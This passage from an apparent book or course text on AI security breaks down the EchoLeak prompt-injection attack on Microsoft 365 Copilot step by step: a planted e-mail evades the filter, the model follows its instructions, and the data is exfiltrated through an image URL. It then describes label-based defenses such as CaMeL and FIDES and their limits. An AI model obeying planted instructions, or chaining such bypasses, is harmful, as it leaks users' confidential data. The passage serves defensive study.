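Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mails, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on it called EchoLeak, which its researchers explained in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*. The victim did not have to click on anything or even open a suspicious message. The attack had four stages:

1. An outsider sent the employee an e-mail containing instructions. The text seemed to address the human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through.
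2. The employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question about work. The search fetched the outsider's e-mail along with internal documents and put them all into the model's input.
3. The model followed the planted instructions. It picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and, in doing so, sent the address with the stolen information in it. Microsoft's restrictions on outside addresses should have stopped this, but the attackers routed the request through a Microsoft service that the restrictions trusted.

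Microsoft rated the flaw critical (9.3 out of 10), fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

Several distinct protections failed here in sequence. The filter misclassified text written to mislead it. The model then followed a stranger's instructions, a failure of integrity that led to a breach of confidentiality. Because the employee never tried to make Copilot break a rule, a test of how well it resists its own users would not have revealed these failures.

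Assuming that safeguards in a chain fail independently because they are defined separately can give a false sense of safety. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But the EchoLeak researchers studied each safeguard in turn and wrote one e-mail that got past them all. Multiplying failure rates measured in separate tests would greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who does the same.

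The defender could also have blocked the last request, which would have kept the information inside the company even though the model had already obeyed the attacker. A system can therefore keep data confidential after an integrity failure, provided that something other than the model controls where data goes.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a control, a system called CaMeL that was developed largely at Google DeepMind. Because a model may follow any instructions it reads, CaMeL divides the work between two models.

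Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant to summarize a referral letter and e-mail the summary to her family doctor. One model sees only her request and writes a short program to fetch the letter, summarize it, look up the doctor's address and send the message. A second model reads the letter and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks these labels against the hospital's policies.

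A hidden line in the letter can't add a step to the program, because the first model finished the program without access to the letter. It also can't change the recipient undetected. If the address came from the letter instead of the hospital's directory, its label would show that, and the software could block the message or request the patient's approval first. The two labels are based on the integrity and secrecy levels of the Biba and Bell-LaPadula models, but they follow individual pieces of data through a task.

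On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, since a request such as "do what the letter asks" requires the assistant to take instructions from the letter.

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same kinds of label but allows more flexible planning. It can store an untrusted document under a name, so that the planning model can handle the document without seeing its text. When the planning model needs a fact from the document, a separate model reads it and answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still influence that answer, but a yes or no leaves little room for instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a successor from 2026, also counts how often the agent has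 to stop and ask a person for approval. Frequent requests are a problem in a hospital, where a nurse who sees fifty in a shift will probably start approving them without reading them.

Labels protect only against failures that involve a forbidden flow of data. They could have stopped Wednesday's stranger if the hospital's login system had shown that he was not a ward doctor, because the record's label would not have listed him as a reader. They would not have helped the father, whose wrong dose came from a trusted model answering a trusted user. Nor would they have stopped Monday's user, because CaMeL treats the user's request as the only instruction to follow. Labels also don't cover memorized training data, because a fact stored in a model's weights has no label when the model outputs it.

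CaMeL might not have stopped Thursday's planted line. The second model could still recommend the attacker's drug in its summary of the letter, and the software might let the summary through because it was going to the patient who had asked for it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their system protects actions and data flows, and a false summary may affect neither. A hospital could mark the summary as derived from an untrusted letter, but someone would still have to check its medical advice.

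Labels also depend on software to enforce them. In February 2026, BleepingComputer's *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails* reported that Copilot had been summarizing messages that companies had labeled confidential and configured it to exclude. The messages were in employees' drafts and sent-items folders, and Microsoft blamed an error in its code. The labels were correct, and no attacker or planted instruction was involved.
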